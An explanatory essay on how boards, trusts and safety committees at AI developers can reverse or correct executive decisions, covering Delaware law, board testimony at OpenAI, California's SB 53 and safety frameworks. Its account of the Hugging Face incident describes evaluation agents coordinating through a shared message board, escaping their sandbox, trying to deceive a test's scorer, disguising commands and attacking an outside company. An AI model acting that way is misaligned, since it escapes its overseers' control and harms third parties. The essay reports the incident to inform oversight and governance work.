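# Can boards or oversight bodies correct an AI developer's executive decisions after the fact?

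## Who decides at an AI developer, and what it means to correct a decision

Executives at the companies that build advanced AI decide which models to train, how to test them, when to release them and which contracts to sign. Directors, trustees, courts and a few other bodies have some power to overrule them. Once executives have made a decision, a board of directors normally has the formal power to cancel it, order a different one, or dismiss the chief executive who made it. But the board first has to find out about the decision, other people then have to comply, and some effects will remain whatever the board orders. For example, nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from strangers who have downloaded them. Few of these powers have been publicly tested at an AI developer, and the untested ones may not work.

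### Executives, directors and the people who choose them

A company's executives, also called officers, run it day to day under a chief executive, and its board of directors supervises them. Most directors have other jobs, and the chief executive is often a director too. OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and the basic rules for them are in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State and SpaceX in Texas, so the details differ for them. In Delaware, the board manages the business or directs those who do, unless the company's charter sets a different arrangement. Directors act by majority vote, so a single director who objects can ask questions but can't overrule anyone.

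A board can delegate nearly all of its powers to a committee of its own members, though the committee cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that the law reserves for a shareholders' vote. A "safety committee" could therefore have the power to halt a launch, or it could only receive reports. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose members come from the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, can halt a release. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

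Shareholders choose the directors, and in Delaware the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove them without giving a reason. Start-ups follow the same pattern, with fewer people involved. Venture capital firms take board seats when they invest, and *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how control of the board gives them a say in hiring and firing senior management.

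An important exception for AI companies is that a charter can create a special class of shares whose holders elect their own directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. Anthropic used this to give power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). In a trust, people called trustees hold property for a stated purpose. The LTBT's trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, hold a class of shares with no economic rights. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares generally let them elect and remove a majority of the directors. OpenAI has a different arrangement with a similar aim, in which a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the for-profit company.

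In late 2026 these bodies stand above the chief executives of six large developers:

| Developer | Above its chief executive | Who elects the directors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Board of the for-profit company | OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Board of Anthropic, PBC | Long-Term Benefit Trust (a majority); shareholders, including the co-founders' Founder LLC (the rest) |
| Google DeepMind | Chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company; then Alphabet's board | Alphabet's shareholders |
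| Meta | Meta's board | Meta's shareholders |
| Microsoft | Microsoft's board | Microsoft's shareholders |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | SpaceX's board | Class B shareholders (a majority); Class A and Class B shareholders together (the rest) |

Five of the six, or their parent companies, now have public shareholders. Anthropic (2026) closed its share offering on November 20, and OpenAI reportedly had no plans to list before 2027 (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*). But public shareholders may have very little voting power. Anthropic's seven co-founders vote through Founder LLC, which has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. Elon Musk held 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX before it listed, according to Axios' *Elon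 Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

SpaceX also differs in who can remove its chief executive. Under its pre-listing prospectus, the *S-1/A*, Class B shares carry ten votes each and their holders elect a majority of the board. Only a vote of Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, according to Gujarat Samachar's *SpaceX IPO filing says only Elon Musk can remove Elon Musk* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. Musk was likely to control that class after the listing. Founders with extra votes are common in technology, but the boards of such companies usually keep the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, even where the founder could block them from using it. Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* noted that SpaceX appears to have dropped that formal power. The word "above" in the SpaceX row therefore refers to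 little more than position on the organization chart.

### What directors owe, and to whom

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to serve others with loyalty and care when managing something on their behalf. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide to its corporate law, loyalty means that directors act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not for themselves. Care means that they inform themselves before deciding, and courts step in only over gross negligence. Judges also apply the business judgment rule. If most of the directors had no conflict of interest, and they decided carefully and in good faith, a court will not second-guess them, however badly things turned out. The rule equally protects a board that overrules its chief executive and one that carefully examines a risky release and lets it stand.

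Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are also public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty to balance these interests is easy to meet under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. An informed decision by a director with no conflict of interest satisfies it if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over the balance. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, which is about 24,100 shares at Anthropic's offering price of $83.

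*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) analyzes a case in which a Delaware court applied these rules on July 29, 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, accepted a rescue from two of its lenders that let them raise their stake in its common stock from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued. Directors of an ordinary company who sell control must seek the best price they can reasonably get, and the plaintiffs wanted MPower's directors held to that standard. The court refused because a duty to maximize price contradicts a duty to balance interests. It then dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had conceded that the directors were disinterested and had challenged their balancing only on price.

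Under this ruling, an AI developer's board should have good legal cover to withdraw a dangerous model even if the company loses revenue, at least if the company is a public benefit corporation (PBC). The ruling does not require the board to withdraw anything. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time in May 2024 that the PBC form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate," which still looks right.

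### Five kinds of correction

Prior approval means that someone else must agree before a decision takes effect. After-the-fact correction is any step someone takes after the decision is made, whether or not it has caused harm. A rule that forbids any release without a committee's signature requires prior approval. If executives can decide on a release by themselves and the committee halts it the night before launch, the committee has corrected them after the fact, even though no customer has used the model.

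Suppose a chief executive releases a coding model, and a month later the board learns that criminals are using it to break into hospital networks. The board could reverse the decision by withdrawing the model and restoring the earlier situation as far as possible. It could change course by leaving the model on sale but tightening the limits on who gets access. It could repair or compensate for the harm by paying for the hospitals' losses. It could sanction the chief executive, up to dismissal. Or it could change the rules for future decisions, for instance by requiring outside testing before later releases.

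Any one of these can happen without the others. Dismissing the chief executive, for example, does not take the model offline. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) give a similar list of consequences in *Who Can Say No?*: correction, remediation, institutional change and, where warranted, sanction. They argue that a public record of who made a decision is only for show if no such consequence can follow from it.

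### What has to go right

All five kinds depend on the same chain of events:

1. Someone with oversight learns of the decision, in enough detail to see what is wrong with it.
2. That person or body has the authority to review it.
3. They are willing to act.
4. The people who must carry out the order obey it.
5. All of this happens while someone can still undo the effects.

A correction fails if any step fails. If, for illustration, each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole correction would succeed only about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This is why a company can look well supervised at every step and still fail to make most corrections.

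To correct a decision, overseers must understand the problem, be willing to act, and be able to make the correction last, and each of these has failed in at least one case. In May 2026, engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorized network traffic from AI agents under evaluation, but Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that they grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. Those engineers had full access, and directors are further from the work. This is one reason why *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends an independent audit function alongside the board's own oversight of senior management. In Switzerland, the financial regulator FINMA had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. OpenAI's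 board did act when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he was back in the job within days after staff and investors revolted.

Timing limits reversal more than other kinds of correction. A board can dismiss somebody or rewrite a policy long after the damage, but Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that when a decision can't be reversed, meaningful control exists only if someone can step in before the effects become permanent. They also call a stop authority that nobody has ever used or tested "a claim, not a fact." That seems a fair standard for what companies may boast about, but an unused power can still have an effect when executives drop a plan because they expect the board to refuse it, although outsiders have no way to count those cases.

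### Formal and real authority

A board or oversight body can have all the legal powers it needs and still have little control over decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, a chief executive might tell the board that a model is ready and hand over a 200-page safety report the evening before the vote. The directors could refuse, but none of them has run a test or could identify an error in the report, so they approve. The chief executive then has real authority over the decision, although formal authority remains with the board.

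Aghion and Tirole, both economists, turned this into a small model. A principal (say, the board) and an agent (management) each try to find out which of several projects is best. The principal succeeds with probability $E$ and the agent with probability $e$. If the principal finds out, she picks her own favorite. If only the agent does, she accepts his proposal, since choosing blindly would be worse. Her expected payoff is

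$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

Here $B$ is what her favorite project is worth to her, $\alpha$ is the fraction of $B$ that she can expect from the agent's favorite, and $g_P(E)$ is her cost of finding out. The agent gets his way with probability $(1-E)e$. If a board learns enough to judge one proposal in five, and management nine in ten, the board really decides 20% of the time and management 72%. In the other 8%, neither knows enough and no proposal goes ahead.

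The board checks until the gain from a little more checking, $B(1-e\alpha)$, equals the added burden, $g_P'(E)$. Directors therefore check less when management is well informed (high $e$) and when they think management shares their goals (high $\alpha$). This is sensible, but the principal in the model knows $\alpha$, whereas a real board has to guess it, largely from what management tells it.

When a principal checks more, the agent expects to be overruled more often and has less reason to gather information, so the principal gains control but loses the agent's initiative. Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overload, urgent decisions, and several superiors who must all agree before intervening. Part-time directors at a company racing its rivals probably face the first two most of the time. Executives may have an even greater advantage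 after the fact than the model implies. In the model, the principal overrules the agent before anyone carries out the project, so the only effort required is finding out about it, while a board that intervenes after a launch must also undo the launch.

The law gives directors little reason to scrutinize what management tells them. Delaware law fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers, although *The Delaware Way* adds that directors should read such material critically. A director who believes management's safety report therefore runs little legal risk, even if the report is wrong. Timing adds to the problem, because directors who get involved only when the documents arrive usually have to rubber-stamp them, as Aghion and Tirole remark.

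## How overseers find out what executives have done

A director who doubts management's report on a new AI model can ask questions about it. But if executives never bring a decision to the board, directors don't know to question it and can't use their powers to reverse it or dismiss someone. The principal in Aghion and Tirole's model always knows that a choice is coming and only has to find out which project is best, whereas real directors may not know there is a choice.

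Directors learn about a company mainly from meetings and briefing papers, and executives usually draft both the agenda and the papers. An executive who expects the board to object to a decision has the most to gain from leaving it out. Boards can also miss things without anyone acting in bad faith. Engineers can notice something odd, misjudge it and tell nobody senior, so the chief executive knows no more than the directors do. OpenAI seems to have had both kinds of failure. It is the best documented developer on this question because a lawsuit put its former leaders under oath and a serious incident led it to publish a timeline. Much less is public about what the boards of Anthropic, Google or SpaceX learn, but that doesn't mean they are better informed.

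Management reports and briefings to board committees carry most of what directors learn, and executives control both. Internal auditors, who check whether the company's own controls work, are employees too, but in a well-run company they report to a committee of directors and not to the managers they audit. Staff can complain to a manager, through a hotline or straight to a director. Outside evaluators can inspect models and records if the company lets them in. Failing all that, directors may read about a decision in the press or hear from somebody it has hurt. Journalists and injured outsiders don't need the executives' cooperation, but they usually find out only after the decision has taken effect. (Political scientists call routine inspection a "police patrol" and a system that waits for complaints a "fire alarm.")

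Outsiders can't easily check whether the internal channels exist. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its for-profit board would have an audit and risk committee of independent directors. Almost a year later, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates critical of the restructuring, found no public confirmation of the committee's existence or membership. The committee may still exist and work well, since companies rarely publish what their auditors find.

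### What OpenAI's former directors say they never heard

Most of the sworn evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. Helen Toner, who was a director when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, testified that the board learned of the launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She had said the same in an interview two years earlier (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, also testified that Sam Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial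 that company prioritized product launches* (2026).

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's return as chief executive, replied to Toner in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Their reply explains why the launch seemed ordinary, but it doesn't contradict Toner's account of how the board heard about it. They have a point, because a company can't clear every demonstration with its directors. But the executives who decided that ChatGPT was too minor to mention misjudged its importance, and the directors had no chance to form their own view.

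The test of GPT-4 in India is more troubling. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release, but in 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without waiting for that review. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes an investigation by The New Yorker, says OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Altman did not mention the test at a meeting of OpenAI's board, and McCauley heard about it informally afterward.

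It isn't clear how much Altman knew at that point. According to the same summary, Microsoft kept the test from OpenAI's leadership at the time, whereas *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, says only that Altman failed to tell the board. In both accounts, a director found out by luck. OpenAI's board couldn't have overruled Microsoft's executives, but once it knew about the test, it could have demanded an explanation and tighter terms for later models.

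Hagey also reports that Altman apparently gave the board false information in winter 2022. He said the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Directors can catch an error like this by asking for the committee's records. They may not be able to rely on other executives to correct it, because those executives may have been misinformed too. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

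McCauley described the effect on the board in a video deposition that jurors saw on May 7. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, as Piedmont Exedra reported. She said that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that her concerns about Altman included lies and resistance to oversight. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a board can't accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive, or a release without a required safety review, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour and had asked him to assume that their version of the facts was true, so his testimony is stronger evidence of what a board should require than of what happened at OpenAI.

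Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified on the same day. She cited the India test as an example of the company's shift from research toward products. She also said that the directors who arrived after Altman's reinstatement lacked the safety experience of those they replaced, and that OpenAI disbanded her team and another safety team in 2024. Directors with less background in safety will miss questions that a specialist would ask, and without dedicated teams, fewer people have the job of noticing problems.

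TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion," the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI. That may well be true, but it has no bearing on what OpenAI's directors knew. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The dispute was over OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't establish that Altman kept the board informed. Toner and McCauley lost the fight over Altman's dismissal, which is a reason for some caution about their accounts. Still, they agree with each other about the ChatGPT launch, and the board's published reply did not deny their account of it.

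### The Hugging Face incident

In 2022 the complaint was that the chief executive didn't pass on important news. In 2026 the news got stuck several levels below him.

OpenAI trains and tests AI agents in sandboxes, computer environments meant to be isolated from each other and, for many tasks, from the internet. The agents could still fetch software packages from an internal server running a program called Artifactory. Some began using the server as a message board, leaving files for other agents to read, and then found ways to reach the internet through it. In July, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26.

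| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | Apparently no one on the staff |
| About May 26 | Agents get internet access through Artifactory | An internal team sees messages and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff trace this to ExploitGym and the message board, and advise that stopping the run is not required |
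| July 4–5 | Agent traffic crashes the server | Responders find that an intruder had administrator control, and take the server offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations | The leaders handling the incident don't know of the message board |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and build a new message board | No one at OpenAI notices |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face finds an intrusion but not its source |
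| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, including OpenAI |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI, then Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

OpenAI's public disclosure came 70 days after the first message. That figure slightly overstates how slow the reporting was, because nobody seems to have noticed anything for the first two weeks. The disclosure came about 56 days after the internal team's observation and 24 days after June 27, when on-call staff had identified both the evaluation and the message board.

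The on-call staff's knowledge did not reach the leaders responsible for the July 5 response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that these leaders did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Other employees had linked the same server to the board eight days earlier. Without that knowledge, the leaders treated the crash as a security breach with a technical fix. They removed the exposed credentials, blocked one route to administrator access, rebuilt the server and restarted the evaluations. Agents were back on the internet within about a day.

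This could happen without anyone hiding anything from the board. The advice not to stop the run came from people on call, who may not have realized it was a decision worth reporting. A board can ask its chief executive to report every major safety decision and still miss one that no executive recognized as such. Executives are still responsible for that, because they decide how much monitoring there is and what staff must escalate. OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

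Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the attack before OpenAI did. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced it, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had accessed its data. The alert two days later concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Investigators then found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. If the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone after July 13, OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect them to the attack.

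Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI admits it could have acted earlier, and that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. No board meets that fast, so directors could realistically have helped only in the six weeks between late May and July 11, by asking why agents had internet access or insisting on an investigation before evaluations restarted.

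It is not publicly known when the SSC, OpenAI's safety committee, first heard. OpenAI told reporters on July 24 that the committee was overseeing its review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), so the SSC knew by then. The technical report names the SSC as a source of independent oversight but does not give the date it was informed. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had learned of the earlier sandbox failures, and asked OpenAI to disclose this. The SSC may have heard in May, at the end of June, or only once the company was preparing its public statement. The date matters because the committee made a poor decision if it knew in June and let the evaluations continue, whereas the failure lies in the reporting if no one told it.

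One reason to suspect a reporting failure is that the main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified in May that the committee had often asked for more data before a final release review. A committee has an obvious occasion to ask questions when a release is planned, but not when a test is internal, unless someone mentions the test or the committee has asked for regular reports on such work.

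OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This pause rule would probably have changed the outcome on June 27. The rules, as OpenAI described them in August, don't require staff to tell directors about an alert at any point.

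### What outside evaluators can add

OpenAI also let in three outside researchers from METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which does AI safety research. They spent six days at the company between late July and mid-August. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

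METR's findings would have helped a director who had only OpenAI's version. OpenAI says a primary driver of the attack was agents looking up solutions online, though it also describes them studying how the test's automated scorer worked. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and were less interested in stealing answers. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that are trying to deceive the scorer. METR also found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The disguises were small in scale, but an overseer who relies on transcripts needs to know that a model may have altered them.

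The investigation was less useful for finding out what people at OpenAI had done. The company limited it to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the warning signs in May, and nearly all the transcripts the researchers read dated from July 7 or later. The company's own investigation was also out of scope, so the researchers couldn't examine why the early observations led to no action, which is the question a board most needs someone independent to answer.

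OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it. METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their findings. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice, the second time with a fuller set of transcripts to fill gaps the team had pointed out.

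These limits exist mostly because management was the client. Executives chose the evaluators, the dates and the questions, and the evaluators sent private reports to the company before publishing. A board committee could commission the work itself, set a scope that includes management's conduct, and receive the first draft. It would still need executives to hand over the data, but the directors would learn something from a refusal. Altman said in September that OpenAI would give third-party evaluators more access, and by October the company was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. The important detail for boards is whether those contracts let the assessors go to the directors without asking management first.

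### Warnings from staff

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they were worried that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. The New York Times, which had seen the messages, reported this on September 29, and Marcus (2026) reproduced the opening of the story in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. When the Times story appeared, the attack was more than two months old and a Senate subcommittee was already asking for records, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

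Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Korbak said the company told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, without giving details. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email, which she had been given for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove.

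On October 8 they published a letter to OpenAI's board members, the SSC and two advisory bodies, Financial Express reported. They urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor what AI models are reasoning about, and warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied the next day that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" (The Indian Express, 2026). The company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that it agreed with the letter on monitoring and outside assessment.

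Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish the evidence. But the directors can ask for the investigation file and interview the people involved. OpenAI has called the investigation thorough but has not said whether any director reviewed it.

Even if the dismissals were fully justified, they could reduce the information that reaches the board. According to the letter, Balesni had coordinated with board members in his work on monitoring and had their support. Such direct contact lets directors check what executives tell them. Employees who now think that contact with directors could end their careers will be more careful about it, and the directors won't know what information they are no longer getting.

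California has tried to protect employee reporting through SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents a way to report concerns anonymously. They must update the employee who made the report every month on their investigation and response. At least once a quarter, they must also share the reports and responses with their officers and directors, but not with any officer or director the report accuses of wrongdoing.

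The quarterly rule is the most useful part for boards, because executives who keep such a warning from the directors now break the law. But it covers a warning only if the employee believes in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who saw agents leaving each other notes in May would have struggled to claim a danger on that scale. Reporting a violation may be easier, since a large developer violates the Act when it fails to follow its own published safety framework. Not For Private Gain notes that this can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

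SB 53 also forbids retaliation against these employees for raising such concerns with the state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with the authority to investigate. That list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so the Act may not protect a researcher dismissed for talking to them. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can then examine reasons for the dismissal that the company would prefer to keep private.

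The timing is also loose. If an OpenAI employee had filed a valid report on May 26 and the company shared reports with its directors at the end of each calendar quarter, the directors would have received it by June 30, 11 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. If the company had already sent that quarter's batch, it could have waited until the end of September.

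## The board's power to reverse an executive decision

If a warning about the agents' message board had reached the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company on June 30, they could have ordered the company to stop the evaluations, and no executive would have had a legal right to refuse. Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law puts the board in charge of the business, so a board can give such an order without a safety policy.

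Directors aren't legally required to run the company day to day. Older statutes could be read to require this, so in 1974 a committee of the American Bar Association changed its model statute to let boards manage a company or direct others who do, according to a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Delaware's statute now has similar wording.

Executives work with delegated authority. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* and § 142, the bylaws or a board resolution sets out what each officer does. A board that has let its chief executive decide on releases can take back that authority, for one model or for all. It can also set limits in advance, for example by requiring its approval for any contract above $50 million.

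Shareholders can't give such orders, even if they own most of the company. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, explains that the law gives only the board the power to manage a company. Shareholders who want a model withdrawn have to persuade the directors or elect new ones. The same applies to Anthropic's LTBT and the OpenAI Foundation, except where the companies' documents give them more power, as OpenAI's do for the SSC.

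### From a meeting to an order

Suppose a company's board has nine directors, including the chief executive. The company has just released a model, and several of the other directors want to withdraw it.

1. Someone calls a meeting. The bylaws usually determine who can do this and how much notice the directors must get. The meeting can take place by phone or video if everyone can hear everyone else, so a board can act within hours if its notice rules allow.
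2. Enough directors attend. The quorum is a majority of the board, here five, unless the charter or bylaws set a different number. The bylaws can lower it to a third of the board, here three.
3. The directors vote. A majority of those present decides, so three votes are enough if five directors attend, and five are needed if all nine do. Abstaining has the same effect as voting no.
4. The board records its decision in a resolution. "Withdraw the model from all customers by 6 p.m. on Friday" is much easier to check than "address the safety concerns."
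5. The board instructs the officers. The order normally goes to the chief executive, but the board can also give it to another officer if it expects the chief executive to stall.
6. The directors check what happened. They can ask for access logs or an outside engineer's confirmation, and set a date to meet again.

Directors can also act without a meeting, but only if all of them consent in writing, so a chief executive who sits on the board can block such action by refusing. A committee that excludes the chief executive can still act by written consent, because it needs only the consent of its own members, but the board must first have given it the power to reverse the decision.

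The law covers the process up to the board's vote, but little of steps 5 and 6. Directors don't have the passwords to the servers and probably couldn't take a model offline themselves. If the engineers and their managers side with the chief executive, the board may have to replace people before anyone carries out its order.

### Contracts with outsiders

A board is freest to reverse decisions that stay inside the company, such as starting a training run. Once an executive has signed a contract, the other party has rights under it that a board resolution can't remove. The directors can tell the company to stop performing the contract, but unless the contract or a legal defense allows this, the company will be in breach and the other party can claim damages.

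An agreement can bind the company even if the executive had no permission to sign it. Suppose the board has privately told the chief executive not to sign any deal above $50 million. The chief executive then signs a three-year, $200 million agreement to supply a model to a maker of hospital software, which doesn't know about the limit. The chief executive lacked *actual authority*, meaning permission from the company, but the deal probably still binds the company because of *apparent authority*. Under this doctrine, a company must honor an agreement if its own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the signer could commit the company.

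Making someone chief executive is usually enough to create that belief for ordinary business deals. The belief has to come from something the company did, so an officer can't create it merely by claiming authority. The software maker would also lose its protection if it knew about the $50 million limit, or if the deal was so unusual, such as a sale of the entire business, that a sensible buyer would have asked for proof of the board's approval. The rule seems fair because the board chose the chief executive and customers can't read its private resolutions.

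The directors can still sanction the chief executive, negotiate an exit, or honor the contract and refuse to renew it. If the contract lets the developer suspend service for safety reasons, they can also withdraw the model without breaching the contract. That clause has to be in place before anything goes wrong, so a board that wants to be able to reverse releases should first check the company's standard contracts.

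The board can also *ratify* the contract, which means adopting an unauthorized act so that the law treats it as authorized from the start. To do so, the directors must know the important facts and accept the whole deal.

Ratification can also happen without a vote. If the directors know about the contract and let the company collect payments for months, a court may treat their silence as approval. A board that discovers an unauthorized deal should therefore object quickly, even if it hasn't decided what to do.

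If the chief executive owned part of the software maker, there would also be a conflict of interest. Section 144 of the Delaware Code protects officers and directors from claims over such a conflict if any one of three conditions is met: disinterested directors approved the deal in good faith and without gross negligence, knowing the material facts; disinterested shareholders approved or ratified it in an informed, uncoerced vote; or the deal is fair to the company and its shareholders. Deals with a controlling shareholder have separate rules. Disinterested shareholders can vote after the deal is signed, so they, like the board, can cure a problem after the fact.

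### Choosing not to reverse

If a board reviews a decision and lets it stand, the business judgment rule protects that choice too. One reason for the rule is that judges know less about the business than directors do. Judges also worry that directors would avoid worthwhile risks if a court could punish them in hindsight.

The rule doesn't protect directors who never considered the question, since they exercised no judgment. Shareholders can then sue over failed oversight, though they seldom win. Directors who want to leave a risky release alone are therefore safer if they discuss it and write down their reasons. They can also hire outside evaluators before deciding. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on outside experts' reports, if the directors reasonably believe that the subject is within the experts' competence and the company selected the experts with reasonable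 care. So the law doesn't push a board to take management's word over an independent check, though it doesn't push the board to ask for one either.

### OpenAI's reversal clause

Some developers publish policies for handling catastrophic risks, called safety frameworks, that describe the board's role. OpenAI released its first framework on December 18, 2023, a few weeks after Sam Altman returned as chief executive. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported that the board could hold back a model even if the company's leadership had judged it safe.

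OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* makes the chief executive, or someone they designate, the default decision-maker, advised by a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group. The board may "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action." This probably added little to the board's legal power, since the same document calls the board OpenAI's ultimate governing body. The promises to give the board information were more valuable, because directors wouldn't have to know what to ask for.

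The next version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated April 15, 2025. It keeps the reversal clause word for word but changes much of what surrounded it:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final decision | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee |
| Board can reverse it | Yes | Yes |
| Regular reports to the board | Monthly, unless changed | None in the rules on decision-making |
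| Documents about decisions | Board receives them without asking | SSC has "visibility into processes" and can require reports |
| Choice of safety advisers | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
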